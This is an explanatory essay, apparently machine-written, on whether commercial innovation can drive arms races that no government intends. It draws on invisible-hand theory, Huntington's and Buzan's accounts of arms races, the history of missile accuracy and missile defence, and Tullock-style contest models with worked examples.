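# Can commercial innovation cause an arms race that no government intends?

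## What are invisible-hand processes and arms races?

Commercial innovation is the work companies do to make better or cheaper goods for sale. Some of those goods, such as the steam engine, later become parts of weapons. British engineers sold steam engines from the early eighteenth century to mine owners, who needed to pump out water, and later to the owners of mills and passenger boats. The engineers who improved the engine for mine owners had no stake in the later naval contest between Britain and France. In 1850 the French navy launched the *Napoléon*, a 92-gun battleship with a steam-driven screw propeller. *Arms Races* (Huntington, 1958) reports that Britain had nothing to match it for two years.

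Companies improve computer chips, small motors, industrial chemicals, gene-editing tools and AI systems for their customers. Many of these technologies are dual-use, meaning that they have military or otherwise harmful uses as well as civilian ones. The question is whether such innovation can cause an arms race that no government intends, and how much danger it adds to that from the races governments pursue on purpose. The term "invisible-hand arms race" combines ideas from two separate literatures, one on social patterns that nobody planned and one on why states arm, and is not the name of an established theory.

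### Patterns without a planner

The image of the invisible hand comes from Adam Smith, the Scottish economist and philosopher. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he describes a merchant who invests at home because he thinks his money is safer there than abroad. The merchant cares only about his own security and gain, yet his choice raises his country's income. Smith writes that an invisible hand leads the merchant "to promote an end which was no part of his intention". Smith used the image sparingly, but twentieth-century economists, especially Paul Samuelson, turned it into a general doctrine that free markets serve the public good.

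Philosophers kept the structure of Smith's example but did not require the outcome to be good. Edna Ullmann-Margalit's essay "Invisible-Hand Explanations" (1978) concerns social patterns that look designed but were not. In what she calls the aggregate version, a mechanism combines the separate actions of many people, each pursuing private aims, into a pattern that none of them intends or foresees. In her other version, which works by selection, a custom lasts because it helps the society that has it to survive. Ullmann-Margalit (1997), in *The Invisible Hand And The Cunning Of Reason*, argued that conservatives who invoke the invisible hand against social planners fail to distinguish the two versions. The same mistake is possible with weapons, since showing that nobody planned an arsenal does not show that it benefits its owners.

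Nozick (1994), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations*, revisits his account of how a state could arise. People join mutual-protection agreements, firms sell protective services, and one firm comes to dominate, which produces something close to a state though nobody meant to found one. Nozick says that "invisible hand" is a descriptive notion, since some patterns that arise this way are undesirable and deliberate intervention might do better. He also describes the opposite, a hidden-hand explanation, which shows that seemingly accidental events follow from somebody's design. Such an explanation may apply to commercial technology, since a government may have paid for research that looks like the work of a free market.

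Thomas Schelling's model of segregation shows how fairly mild individual preferences can produce a bad pattern that nobody wanted. *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered* (Curren, 1987) describes the version that Ullmann-Margalit uses. Seventy people, 35 white and 35 black, live one to a house along a line in random order. Each wants only to avoid being in the racial minority in their immediate neighbourhood, which is their own house and the four on either side. Anyone dissatisfied moves to the nearest place that meets this preference. After two rounds of moving, everyone is content and the line has settled into six segregated clusters.

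Curren thinks that Ullmann-Margalit asks too little of an invisible-hand explanation, because she treats it as a series of stages that sound normal when told in order. He wants it to identify what causes each stage to lead to the next, which in Schelling's case is the wish of dissatisfied residents to move. This requirement is useful for any account of commerce and weapons. For example, "Companies improved their motors, and later two countries raced" does not identify what connects the two stages.

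Ullmann-Margalit also requires that the people involved not foresee the result, which is too strict. Curren replies that a trader may foresee where the price of beets will settle, and may even try to push it there, but his foresight is irrelevant to the explanation if he has no power over the market. Tieffenbach (2013), in *Invisible-hand explanations*, separates foreseeing from intending with the example of doctors who act in a way they know will lead to a patient's death without intending to kill. By the same reasoning, an engineer who suspects that her motor will end up in a bomb can still be part of an invisible-hand process, as long as that is not why she builds it.

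Tieffenbach goes further and allows people in an invisible-hand process to intend the overall result, provided that each acts alone and does not see the action as something they do together. This definition is probably too broad for arms races. Rival governments rarely agree to race as a joint project, so almost every deliberate race would count as an invisible-hand process, and the definition would no longer separate intended races from unintended ones. The narrower definition works better, in which many people pursue their own aims and none of them acts in order to bring about the overall result.

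### What counts as an arms race

The encyclopedia entry *Arms Race* traces the term to the 1850s, the decade of the steam battleships. It says that after the First World War people first came to see arms races as a special pathology that needed explaining.

Huntington's definition of an arms race is still a good starting point. In an arms race, two states or coalitions keep adding to their arms in peacetime, in competition with each other, because of conflicting purposes or mutual fear. Each side must be responding to the other, so Huntington does not count weapons that a government buys to help an industry or reduce unemployment. He also excludes the United States' naval expansion in the 1880s and 1890s, which it carried out without apparent regard to any other power.

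He ties the point to the way states set their goals. A relative goal depends on what a rival has, as Britain's did for its largest warships. An absolute goal does not, and Britain took that approach to cruisers, which it thought its empire needed whatever other navies did. If every state had absolute goals, Huntington argues, arms races would be impossible. So two armies that both buy better radios because better radios have come on the market are modernising. They start to race when each decides what to buy by looking at the other. (The political scientist Barry Buzan's term "arms dynamic" covers both kinds of behaviour.)

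Huntington then distinguishes quantitative races, in which states add more of the same forces, from qualitative ones, in which they replace their forces with more effective kinds. His main example of a quantitative race is between the German and French armies from 1871 to 1914. A German bill of 1880, for instance, added 25,000 men and cited military reforms abroad as the reason. The Anglo-French naval race became qualitative. In 1852 Britain had 73 sailing ships of the line to France's 45, but France concentrated on steam ships of the line, and by 1858 each navy had 29. France then moved to ironclads and matched or led Britain from 1860 to 1865. Britain then outbuilt France, and by 1866 it had 19 ironclads to France's 13.

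A qualitative race needs a supply of new technology, which commercial innovation could provide. Naval technology had hardly changed for almost three centuries before the Industrial Revolution sped up its development, and Huntington writes that the new weapons "inevitably stimulated arms races". But his own history suggests that steam intensified a rivalry that politics had already started. The naval race began in 1841, nine years before the *Napoléon*, when France suddenly raised its number of seamen from about two-thirds of the British figure to near equality. Relations had worsened over Syria, Tahiti and Spain. Huntington also holds that every race is fundamentally quantitative, because it starts when two governments disagree about the proper ratio of strength between them, and a new weapon leaves the ratio each wants roughly unchanged.

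By the 1970s people used the phrase "arms race" so loosely that the American strategist Wohlstetter, in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, asked what was supposed to be racing. It could be the budget for nuclear forces, the number of launchers or warheads, their total explosive energy, or qualities such as accuracy. These measures can show different trends. For example, putting several warheads on one missile raises the number of warheads but not the number of launchers. American spending on strategic forces had fallen steeply from its plateau of 1956 to 1961, while many writers were describing an upward spiral.

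Wohlstetter also objected to the formula "action and reaction". If a reaction can be an increase, a cut or no change, the formula explains nothing because it fits every outcome. A larger threat also does not always provoke a larger response. He cites a 1958 study which supposed that the Soviet Union would need 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and that the West might then build half a million missiles. These would have cost more than the national product of the United States, and a government with other things to pay for would have stopped building long before reaching that number.

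### Why states that want only safety may still race

A security dilemma exists when the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure and prompt them to arm. The first state then feels less safe and arms again. This can happen even if no state wants conquest, and bad information makes it worse. Huntington notes that in 1914 the Germans thought the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French thought the German army had 134,000 more than theirs. In 1909 Britain built four extra battleships because it wrongly suspected Germany of exceeding its announced programme.

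Dual-use technology makes it easier for governments to misread each other's intentions. A chemical plant or a shipyard adds to a society's latent military capability, meaning the weapons it could soon make from its existing civilian knowledge and industry. A government that cannot tell whether a neighbour's chemical plant will make fertiliser or explosives may arm itself in case it makes explosives.

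The severity of the dilemma depends partly on the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attacking compared with holding what one has. A state can protect itself without threatening others much when defence is easier, but when attack is easier, the same spending frightens neighbours more and each side has reason to strike early. Commercial products can shift this balance in either direction. Barbed wire, which American firms sold to fence in cattle, later strengthened the trenches of the First World War, while tracked farm tractors helped to inspire the tank.

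The political scientist Charles Glaser argues that racing can be the best policy even for a state that wants only security, for instance when attack has the advantage or when new technology makes obsolete the weapons in which the state led. Britain fits the second condition in the 1850s, when its lead in sailing ships lost much of its value after steam battleships appeared. This is the kind of connecting mechanism that Curren asks for, in which an invention wipes out a state's lead and the state rebuilds out of caution, without any ambition to dominate.

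### Three intentions inside one word

Calling an arms race "unintended" does not specify who failed to intend what. An inventor or a company intends to make a product, and may or may not have weapons in mind. Someone else, perhaps years later, intends to turn the product into a weapon, a step that may be called conversion. A government may also intend to compete with a particular rival.

The race to build steam warships was a deliberate arms race between states, though it drew on commercial technology. Only the steam engine's inventors lacked a military purpose. French naval designers adapted the engine for warships, and Napoleon III pushed to build them during a long rivalry with Britain.

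In an invisible-hand arms race, inventors would be designing products for customers and no government would want to outbuild another, but somebody would still have to decide to make the weapons. Two governments might each convert the same civilian product into a weapon for protection, alarm each other by doing so, and convert more in response. They would choose each conversion without intending the rivalry. Responsibility also depends on how much work conversion takes. If it takes ten years of military engineering, most of the credit or blame belongs to the state that paid for it, but if a workshop can do it in an afternoon, commercial developers have already done nearly all the work.

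### Three claims and what would test them

People who worry about commerce and weapons may have any of three claims in mind, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for another.

The capability claim is that commercial progress raises destructive power. Evidence for it would include weapons that became cheaper, more accurate or more lethal because firms improved a component for civilian buyers. The claim would be weaker if the decisive improvements came from military laboratories, or if the civilian product depended on military funding, which would be Nozick's hidden hand. Gains in defence also count against it, because a product that makes attacks cheaper but easier to stop may leave the world no more dangerous than before.

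The competition claim, that commercial progress draws rivals into a race none of them sought, requires more to be true. The best evidence would be two governments that had no plan to outdo each other, began to arm after a civilian technology changed what each could do, and gave the other's weapons as their reason. A quarrel that came before the technology counts against the claim, as in the Anglo-French case. So does parallel buying by states with absolute goals. Wohlstetter's complaint applies here too. The claim has to specify which weapons should increase and in response to what, or no evidence could refute it. The competition claim does not strictly depend on the capability claim, because governments respond to what they believe, as Britain did when it added four battleships in response to German ships that did not exist.

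The comparison claim is that commercial innovation is as large a source of catastrophic risk as deliberate racing. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of harm to a large share of humanity, or of a lasting collapse of civilisation. There is no record of such catastrophes to count, so the evidence has to be indirect. Credible routes to mass death that use commercial products and need no state weapons programme would support the claim. They could support it even if the competition claim were false, since a small group with a cheap and highly destructive tool could cause mass death without an arms race. The claim would be weaker if most routes still depended on arsenals that governments built on purpose, or if only states could carry out conversion at that scale.

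We can compare the two sources by estimating how far the total risk would fall without each of them, but these reductions need not add up to the total. Suppose that a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening and requires both a state weapons programme and a cheap commercial tool. Removing either would eliminate the full 1 per cent, so each source is responsible for all of the risk, and it isn't useful to ask which contributes more. The comparison is useful only for dangers that one source could produce without the other, or that one of them makes much more likely.

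## Does technology drive arms races independently of governments?

Huntington held that the inventions of the Industrial Revolution stimulated arms races, but the naval race he described began with a political quarrel. Buzan (1987), in *An Introduction to Strategic Studies*, gives technology a larger role, arguing that general technical progress, much of it civilian, pushes states to keep renewing their weapons even when no government wants to get ahead of another. He calls this pressure the technological imperative, and it is probably the closest that strategic studies comes to a theory of arms races that no government intends.

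### Three models of why states arm

The technological imperative is one of three models that Buzan sets out. In the action-reaction model, states arm because of what other states do or seem about to do. Britain's four extra battleships of 1909 fit this model. If the model is right, a state should slow down when its rival does.

In the domestic structure model, the causes of an arms race lie inside each state. Modern weapons take years to develop, so governments keep permanent laboratories and arms factories instead of setting them up in a crisis. Laboratory scientists routinely propose new weapons, factory owners want another order when the current one runs out, and each armed service wants a larger budget. A foreign threat helps these groups make their case, but they have reasons to make it without one. Such a state might keep arming for some time after its rival had stopped.

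Models that attribute arms races to rivalry between states or to domestic arms industries don't explain why better weapons keep becoming available. The French admirals of 1750 had a powerful rival and dockyards that needed orders, but nobody could yet have built them a steam battleship. According to the technological imperative model, better weapons become possible because knowledge and industry advance as a whole, mostly for reasons unrelated to war. The equipment of a state with no particular enemy and no powerful arms industry would therefore still fall behind.

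All three models can be true of the same weapon, which makes them hard to test. An air force may buy a new fighter to respond to a rival's fighter, keep a factory open and replace obsolete electronics, all at once. *The motivations and unintended consequences of the US pursuit of missile defense* (Sankaran, 2025) cites political scientist James Kurth's 1971 complaint about the "thicket of theories" in this field. After a government buys a weapon, several theories each seem enough to explain the purchase, even though they sometimes could not have predicted it. To separate the models, we would need to know what would have happened without one of the causes, such as whether the air force would have bought the fighter if its rival had scrapped its own.

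### From civilian progress to rearmament

The argument for the technological imperative begins with civilian industry. Suppose electronics firms learn to make smaller and faster circuits because people want better televisions and computers. Nobody has built a new weapon yet, but engineers could now design a better missile than the best one of ten years ago, so civilian progress has raised the standard for an up-to-date weapon.

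Weapons already in service then lose value. An old missile flies as far as before, but it may no longer get past a defence that uses the new circuits. How fast weapons lose value depends on the pace of civilian progress and how much of it carries over to weapons.

Governments modernise their forces to keep up. Buzan calls this routine modernisation maintenance of the military status quo and distinguishes it from arms racing. A state that replaces its old missiles only to stay as safe as before is maintaining the status quo, even though each generation is more capable than the last.

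A neighbour can see a state's better missiles but not its reason for buying them. It may conclude that the state is trying to get ahead, and buy more than it would have bought for upkeep alone. *Technology, Politics and the Dynamics of the Arms Race*, a 1987 dissertation in philosophy, describes this problem with multiple-warhead missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union each judged the other's intentions by what these missiles could do more than by what its leaders said. When a rival judges intentions this way, a government cannot easily modernise without alarming it.

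Whether better technology weakens existing weapons depends partly on politics. An old missile loses value only against an opponent who has, or might soon have, something newer. A coastguard that chases smugglers in fishing boats can keep its old patrol vessels for decades, however much electronics improve, unless the smugglers buy faster boats. Similarly, a state with what Huntington calls absolute goals does not measure itself against others, so it has little reason to treat new technology as a threat. The technological imperative therefore includes a weak form of action and reaction, because even without a hostile rival it depends on governments worrying about what others could do with the same technology.

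### The disarmed country

Buzan supports his case with a thought experiment about a country that has disarmed. If the country has the industry of the 1920s, it could rearm only with weapons such as biplanes and early tanks. If it has the industry of a later decade, it could make much more destructive weapons, perhaps including nuclear missiles. Its latent military capability therefore grows as its industry advances, even though it keeps no army and spends nothing on arms.

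The example is a good argument for one version of the capability claim. It suggests that even a treaty that destroyed every weapon in the world would not stop the capacity for destruction from growing, because the signatories would keep learning to make better engines, chemicals and computers. If they ever rearmed, they would start with better technology than earlier generations had.

It supports the competition claim less strongly. Two disarmed neighbours with advanced industry would each have to consider whether the other might rearm first, and going first could be a large advantage if modern factories can produce powerful weapons quickly. That is a reason to expect nervousness, but whether it leads to rearmament depends on the relations between the two countries and on how long they need to convert their industry to weapons production. A neighbour that needs five years to build a bomb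 gives more warning than one that needs five weeks.

The comparison between decades also assumes that industry would have advanced at a similar rate without military spending. Governments paid for much of the nuclear and aviation technology that industry gained between the 1920s and the 1980s. If the world had disarmed in 1925, its civilian industry might have been less dangerous in 1985 than it was.

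Buzan calls states "riders, and not the horse itself" in this process. Governments can speed up technology through military research and steer it towards particular weapons, but in his account it would keep advancing without them. That still leaves governments a large role, because faster circuits lead to new missiles only if somebody designs, pays for and deploys them, and this has usually been a government.

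In 1987 he concluded that states have no way out of the security dilemma, because nobody can stop technology from flowing out of civilian industry into the military. *The Technological Imperative in Strategic Thought*, Reppy's (1990) review of the book, describes how its two main ideas combine to support this conclusion. One is anarchy, which in international relations means that states have no government above them to keep the peace. The other is the technological imperative. Rival states draw on a steady stream of new weapons, and technical change keeps upsetting any stable balance they reach, including nuclear deterrence.

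### Technology creep and the military laboratories

Several writers of the 1970s and 1980s also held that technology drives arms races, but most of them made a different argument from Buzan's. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who wrote about science policy, and Marek Thee, a peace researcher in Oslo, were both concerned with research that governments fund to get weapons. Brooks examined it in *The Military Innovation System and the Qualitative Arms Race* (1975), and Thee in *The Dynamics of the Arms Race, Military R&D and Disarmament* (1978). Thee (1989), in *Military Technology*, called military technology a "driving force" behind the arms race. Their arguments are closer to the domestic structure model than to the idea that civilian technology such as televisions and passenger aircraft makes states rearm.

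The journalist Deborah Shapley used the phrase "technology creep" as the title of a 1978 series of articles in *Science*, mainly about the growing accuracy of intercontinental missiles. Sankaran, who builds on her work, defines it as the development and purchase of weapons whose improved technology makes them surprisingly powerful, without policy makers first debating the effect on strategic stability. (A nuclear balance is stable in this sense when neither side fears that it could lose the ability to retaliate by waiting.) Engineers make a sensor slightly more sensitive or a gyroscope slightly steadier, and after some years these gains add up to a performance that people had thought infeasible.

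Officials, military officers, project managers and engineers drive weapons technology forward as they bargain over their own interests. Senior politicians rarely decide a weapon's technical details, and they like to keep many lines of research open because they fear that a rival will exploit whatever they give up. Herbert York, the Pentagon's first director of defence research and engineering, blamed "a sort of technological exuberance" among American scientists rather than malice. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista noted that private firms sometimes started weapons research at their own expense, though the government later reimbursed much of the cost.

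Technology creep partly resembles an invisible-hand process. An engineer wants an elegant solution and a manager wants the project to survive, and together they produce a weapon that frightens another country, without either intending to. But unlike the market for televisions, the whole process runs on government money and its customers are armed forces, so a legislature can end it by cutting a budget.

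American missile defence is Sankaran's main example. Since 2001 the United States has spent more than $67 billion on a system to protect its territory against a small number of missiles, and successive governments have said it is meant to stop missiles from countries such as North Korea, not from Russia or China. Meanwhile the parts have kept improving. A new naval radar turned out to be almost 100 times more sensitive than the one it replaces. American officials once ridiculed Russian worries that a ship-based interceptor designed for regional defence might hit intercontinental missiles, but the United States later scheduled tests of it against such a target. As many as 50 ships could eventually carry such interceptors.

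In 2011 the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, said that a new arms race would begin unless the two sides agreed on the scale of the American programme. Russia and China have since developed and tested weapons that could defeat missile defences, such as hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons. Sankaran argues that American policy unintentionally contributed to this. This is plausible, though Russian and Chinese leaders had an interest in blaming the United States for weapons they may also have wanted for other reasons. If the explanation is correct, it comes close to what the competition claim needs, but with the large difference that the improvements came from a military programme.

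### Arming against what a rival might invent

American nuclear planning in the 1960s is more useful for the competition claim, because it involved weapons that nobody had yet built. The Soviet Union had a limited missile defence, and American planners worried that it might suddenly become much better. They therefore planned against what they called a "greater than expected" threat, a Soviet defence stronger than even the highest American intelligence estimates. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in 1967 that the evidence made little difference, because planners had to assume that a limited system could grow into a highly capable one.

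This way of planning produced a larger arsenal than the Pentagon thought deterrence required. The Pentagon had decided that being able to destroy 20 per cent of the Soviet population and 50 per cent of Soviet industry would be enough to deter an attack. The arsenal of the late 1960s could destroy 50 per cent of the population and 80 per cent of the industry, according to Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, two former defence officials whom Sankaran cites. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told the Senate in 1968 that the United States had acquired missiles with multiple warheads to stay ahead of anything the Soviets might conceivably do.

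A government that plans in this way could respond to a rival's latent military capability as well as to its weapons. If it must guard against everything the rival might build, then progress in the rival's civilian electronics or chemistry gives it more to guard against. Civilian progress could therefore contribute to competition before anyone converts the technology to military use.

But the evidence comes from two superpowers that already had nuclear weapons aimed at each other, and the technology that worried the Americans was a military system under construction. Most governments do not treat every advance in a neighbour's industry as a threat. Belgium, for example, does not plan for the worst that the Dutch electronics industry could do. Worst-case planning probably makes an existing rivalry more sensitive to technology, but there is much less reason to think that it creates rivalries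 between friendly states.

### Was missile accuracy inevitable?

The improvement in nuclear missile accuracy can look inevitable, as if the technology were advancing on its own. American missiles became more accurate over several decades, and by the 1980s they could threaten Soviet missiles in the ground. The improvement drew on electronics, materials science and inertial navigation, which finds a vehicle's position by measuring its movements with gyroscopes and accelerometers.

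The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied this history in *Inventing Accuracy* and came to a different conclusion. According to Sankaran, MacKenzie found that missile accuracy came from long cooperation among ambitious engineers, laboratories, companies, and political and military leaders. Enterprising individuals had to persuade these groups and keep them working together. Accuracy was neither an inevitable result of technical progress nor something politicians ordered from scientists.

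Charles Stark Draper, who directed the Instrumentation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the most important of these people. For decades he and his colleagues improved inertial navigation in small steps, and he was good at convincing sceptics that the next step was worth paying for. They were not especially interested in missiles. According to MacKenzie, they would "have been just as happy making civil air inertial navigators more accurate".

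The United States Air Force, however, was the only agency willing to pay for large improvements in missile accuracy. It wanted to be able to destroy Soviet nuclear forces, and a missile has to land much closer to destroy an underground silo than to destroy a city. Analysts supported the air force by arguing that the Soviets would acquire accurate missiles whatever the United States did. Senior policy makers made no concerted attempt to work out in advance how accurate missiles would affect the nuclear balance. When the missiles entered service, Soviet leaders saw them as a sign that the United States might be able to destroy their forces in a first strike.

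This is strong evidence against the simple form of the technological imperative. The engineers had the skill and enthusiasm to improve navigation in general, but a military customer with a particular strategy was needed to turn their work into missiles that could destroy silos. A government that planned only to retaliate against cities would have had far less use for the extra accuracy. The analysts' argument about the Soviets also shows how believing that a technology is inevitable can help bring it about, because a government that thinks its rival is certain to get a weapon has a reason to build it first.

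The case is less decisive against a more modest version of the claim. Draper was indifferent between aircraft and missiles, so the same improvements could in principle have come from civilian work. If airlines had been willing to pay for ever more precise navigation, missile designers might have obtained much of their accuracy as a by-product. Accuracy depended on the air force because commercial customers did not want enough of it. When commercial customers want as much performance as they can get, as with computing, a military buyer has less influence over the pace of improvement, though it still decides whether to put the result in a weapon.

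### The dispute over technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that societies must adapt to it. Critics read Buzan's 1987 book as determinist. Reppy replied that anyone who looks closely at how inventions arise and spread will conclude instead that new technology results from social and political choices, and is therefore open to political control.

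Her premise is sound, and the missile case supports it, but her conclusion does not follow as directly as it seems to. In Schelling's model of segregation, every resident chooses freely where to live, and streets become segregated even though nobody chose that outcome. Similarly, each firm may choose what to develop and each government what to buy, while no one controls the total. Political control would require the governments to act together, or one of them to accept the risk of falling behind. Acting together is easier with weapons than with houses because a few governments buy most of the advanced weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union did so on missile defence when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, though the treaty restricted a military system and not the civilian electronics industry.

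In *Military Technology Races* (1999), the political scientist Vally Koubi explains states' spending on military research by the distribution of power between them. If she is right, two countries with access to the same civilian technology may put very different amounts of effort into turning it into weapons, depending on where each stands relative to its rival. The technological imperative alone cannot explain that difference, though it may explain why both have to spend something.

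Political rivalry also appears to affect the supply of technology, which Buzan treats as largely independent in his image of the horse. The political scientist Helen Milner argues in *Technological Change and the International System* that purely economic factors cannot explain why new technologies have spread around the world in waves. Governments' policies to promote new technology were related to their worries about rising international competition, and a competitive international system is an important incentive for technical change. If so, some of the civilian progress that makes weapons obsolete, and so appears to cause rivalry, is a result of that rivalry. A correlation between fast technical progress and arms races would therefore not be enough to show that the technology caused the races.

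Buzan moved some way towards his critics when he rewrote the book with Eric Herring as *The Arms Dynamic in World Politics* (1998). Andrew Ross's review described the new version as an attempt to avoid the technological determinism of the old one. Buzan and Herring hold that the arms dynamic does not directly determine what happens between states, but strongly shapes the context in which they act and what they can do.

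Nuclear weapons illustrate this weaker position. Germany and Japan have had the science and industry to make them for decades, and neither has done so. If latent capability led to weapons by itself, both would have large arsenals. Yet neither country could ignore the technology, and both responded to the pressure Buzan describes by allying with the United States and relying on its promise of nuclear protection.

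Other governments have had similar room to choose. A state whose equipment is ageing can replace all of it or only the part that matters for defence, and it can negotiate limits with a neighbour or accept being somewhat weaker for a while. Civilian progress changes the risks of these options. Waiting is riskier when a rival could use parts that anyone can buy to make the state's weapons obsolete in three years than when those weapons stay useful for thirty.

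## Can rising civilian productivity produce an arms race in a simple model?

Buzan argued that civilian progress pushes states to renew their weapons, but he did not say how much more they would spend. If factories everywhere became ten times better at making weapons, governments might spend more on arms, less, or the same. Economists who study conflict can answer this with a simple model.

The economist Gordon Tullock published the basic formula in 1980, in work on people who compete for political favours. Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the same reasoning covers wars, lawsuits and strikes. Stergios Skaperdas has developed the approach since the 1990s. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, define conflict as an interaction in which the parties choose costly inputs that work against each other. One side's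 guns offset the other's, whereas more flour in a bakery makes the baker's labour more useful.

### How much two rivals spend

Two rivals want a prize worth V, such as a disputed province. Rival 1 spends m1 on arms and rival 2 spends m2. Rival 1's chance of winning is

m1^d / (m1^d + m2^d)

and rival 2 has the remaining chance. The number d measures how decisive an advantage in arms is. A rival that spends twice as much as its opponent wins 59 per cent of the time if d is 0.5, 67 per cent if d is 1, and 74 per cent if d is 1.5. The two sides don't have to fight. The same fraction can stand for the share of the province each would get in a settlement, since both know who would probably win a war.

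Each side loses the money it spends on arms whether it wins or not, so rival 1's expected gain is

V × m1^d / (m1^d + m2^d) − m1.

It keeps spending until one more unit of money raises its expected winnings by exactly one unit. In calculus, this means setting the slope of the first term equal to 1:

d × V × m1^(d−1) × m2^d / (m1^d + m2^d)^2 = 1.

The rivals are identical, so in equilibrium they spend the same amount, m. The left side then simplifies to dV/(4m), which gives m = dV/4.

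Suppose the prize is worth 100 and d is 1. Each rival spends 25, wins half the time and comes out 25 ahead on average. Neither can do better by changing only its own spending. If one spent 30 while the other stayed at 25, its expected gain would be about 24.5, and if it spent 20, about 24.4. Both would prefer to disarm, split the prize and get 50 each. But Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, explain why that agreement is hard to keep without a higher authority to enforce it. If one side had no arms, the other could take the whole prize with a tiny force.

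People come fairly close to the prediction when d is 1. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, discuss a laboratory experiment in which pairs competed for a prize of 8 dollars. The formula predicts that each player will spend 2 dollars, and players spent 2.24 dollars on average. However, the players were not governments, and they risked only a few dollars.

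### Better weapons for everyone

Now suppose that civilian technology makes both sides' arms ten times as effective. The factor of ten cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction, so each side's chance of winning depends on spending exactly as before, and each still spends 25. But the same money now buys ten times the destructive power, so a war would do far more damage.

Corchón's *The theory of contests* includes the price of arms in the formula and reaches the same result. If a missile costs a tenth as much, each side buys ten times as many and spends the same total. Commercial progress has then made both arsenals ten times as destructive, which supports the capability claim. The result does not support the competition claim, because neither government is trying any harder to beat the other.

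The result depends heavily on the assumption that equal improvements cancel out. Corchón describes a proof by Skaperdas that Tullock's formula follows from a short list of conditions, one of which is that multiplying everyone's effort by the same number leaves everyone's chances unchanged. This condition does not come from studies of wars, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote in 2006 that they knew of no empirical estimates of how arms translate into victories.

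More destructive weapons may also change how much the rivals have at stake. If a war would now ruin half the province, the prize is worth only 50 and each side spends 12.5. But if the loser would now be destroyed as a country, instead of just losing a province, the prize might rise to 200, and each side would spend 50.

### Better weapons for one side

Skaperdas and Vaidya add a term to the formula to represent an advantage that one side has when both spend the same amount, such as better military technology or favourable geography. If rival 1's arms become twice as effective and rival 2's stay the same, then with d at 1 and a prize of 100, each spends about 22.2 and rival 1 wins two times in three. Both spend less than before, because rival 2 has less hope of winning and rival 1 has less need to spend. With a tenfold advantage, each spends about 8.3 and rival 1 wins 91 per cent of the time.

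This matters for commercial technology because firms usually sell to more than one country. If the leader owes its tenfold advantage to special electronics, the weaker side can catch up once ordinary shops sell electronics that are just as good. Each side then spends 25, three times as much as before. Neither government wants the province any more than it did, and the firms were only looking for customers. This is probably the clearest way civilian progress can increase military effort in the basic model, although the two governments were already rivals.

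Leaders may not relax as much as the model predicts. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) compares this prediction with the behaviour of contestants of unequal ability and finds that the stronger ones' effort does not fit it, possibly because they do not expect their weaker opponents to ease off. A leading state that made the same mistake would keep spending heavily against a rival that had nearly given up, so the rival's later progress would change total spending less.

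### Changes that make rivals spend more

Civilian technology can make an advantage in arms more decisive. Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain that d is higher when luck has less influence on who wins. Better cameras and computers might raise d, because an army that can see its targets wastes less of its superiority. At d = 1.5, each rival spends 37.5 instead of 25. Technology that makes forces easier to hide could lower d, and at d = 0.5 each rival spends 12.5.

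Greater decisiveness cannot push spending up forever. At d = 2, each rival spends 50, which is all it can expect to win. Above d = 2, both rivals would lose money on average if they followed the formula, so each would do better to spend nothing, and the simple solution fails. Baye and colleagues show that the rivals then have to vary their spending unpredictably, and that their combined spending never exceeds the prize on average. In the laboratory experiment, players at d = 3 spent an average of $3.34 each on a prize of $8, far below the $6 given by the simple formula.

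Cheaper entry also raises total spending. Suppose that five rivals compete for the prize instead of two, again with d at 1. Each spends only 16, because its chance of winning has fallen to one in five, but together they spend 80 instead of 50. Civilian technology could bring in new rivals if it saved them the expense of building their own laboratories and test ranges. Before the cost of entry, each rival in a two-sided contest expects to gain 25, each of three expects 11.1, and each of five expects 4. If it costs 20 to enter, a third rival would lose money by joining. If the cost falls to 3, there is room for five. (Corchón cites work suggesting that the formula is harder to justify with three or more contestants, so the figure of 80 is less reliable than the figure of 50.)

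Each side's spending rises in proportion to the value of the prize, V, so a province worth twice as much brings twice the spending on each side. Industry can raise V without changing any weapon. For example, a barren desert may become worth fighting over when carmakers start to need the lithium under it.

### Weapons that go out of date

The contest model covers a single round of spending, but an arsenal lasts for years and loses value as technology improves. Suppose a government wants to keep an arsenal worth 100, and the arsenal loses 5 per cent of its value a year. Replacement then costs 5 a year. If faster civilian progress raises the loss to 20 per cent, replacement costs 20 a year. The budget quadruples, although the government's aims and the value of its arsenal stay the same.

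After five years without purchases, an arsenal that loses 5 per cent of its value a year keeps 77 per cent of it, while one that loses 20 per cent a year keeps 33 per cent. A neighbour may also mistake the larger budget needed to maintain the second arsenal for an attempt to get ahead.

But the example assumes that the government will keep an arsenal worth 100 whatever it costs. In the contest model, governments compare costs with gains. Suppose two rivals compete every year for a prize worth 20, with d at 1. If arsenals lose 5 per cent of their value a year, each rival keeps an arsenal worth 100 and spends 5 a year on it. If they lose 20 per cent, each rival lets its arsenal shrink to 25 and still spends 5. So faster obsolescence raises spending when governments stick to a fixed level of strength, for example because a war plan lists a certain number of targets. Otherwise it may leave both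 sides with smaller arsenals.

### When the economy itself is the prize

So far the prize has been outside the rivals' own economies. In guns-versus-butter models, each country divides its resources between arms and consumer goods, and the countries compete for some or all of those goods. Civilian productivity then affects both the size of the prize and how many consumer goods a country gives up to make arms.

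In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's version, two equal countries with 100 units of labour each put half of it into arms when d is 1. If technology doubles what labour can produce in all work, including arms production, each country produces twice as many arms. But if it doubles only what labour can produce in consumer goods, neither country changes the amount of labour it puts into arms. There is twice as much to seize, but moving a worker into arms production also loses twice as many goods, and the two effects cancel out.

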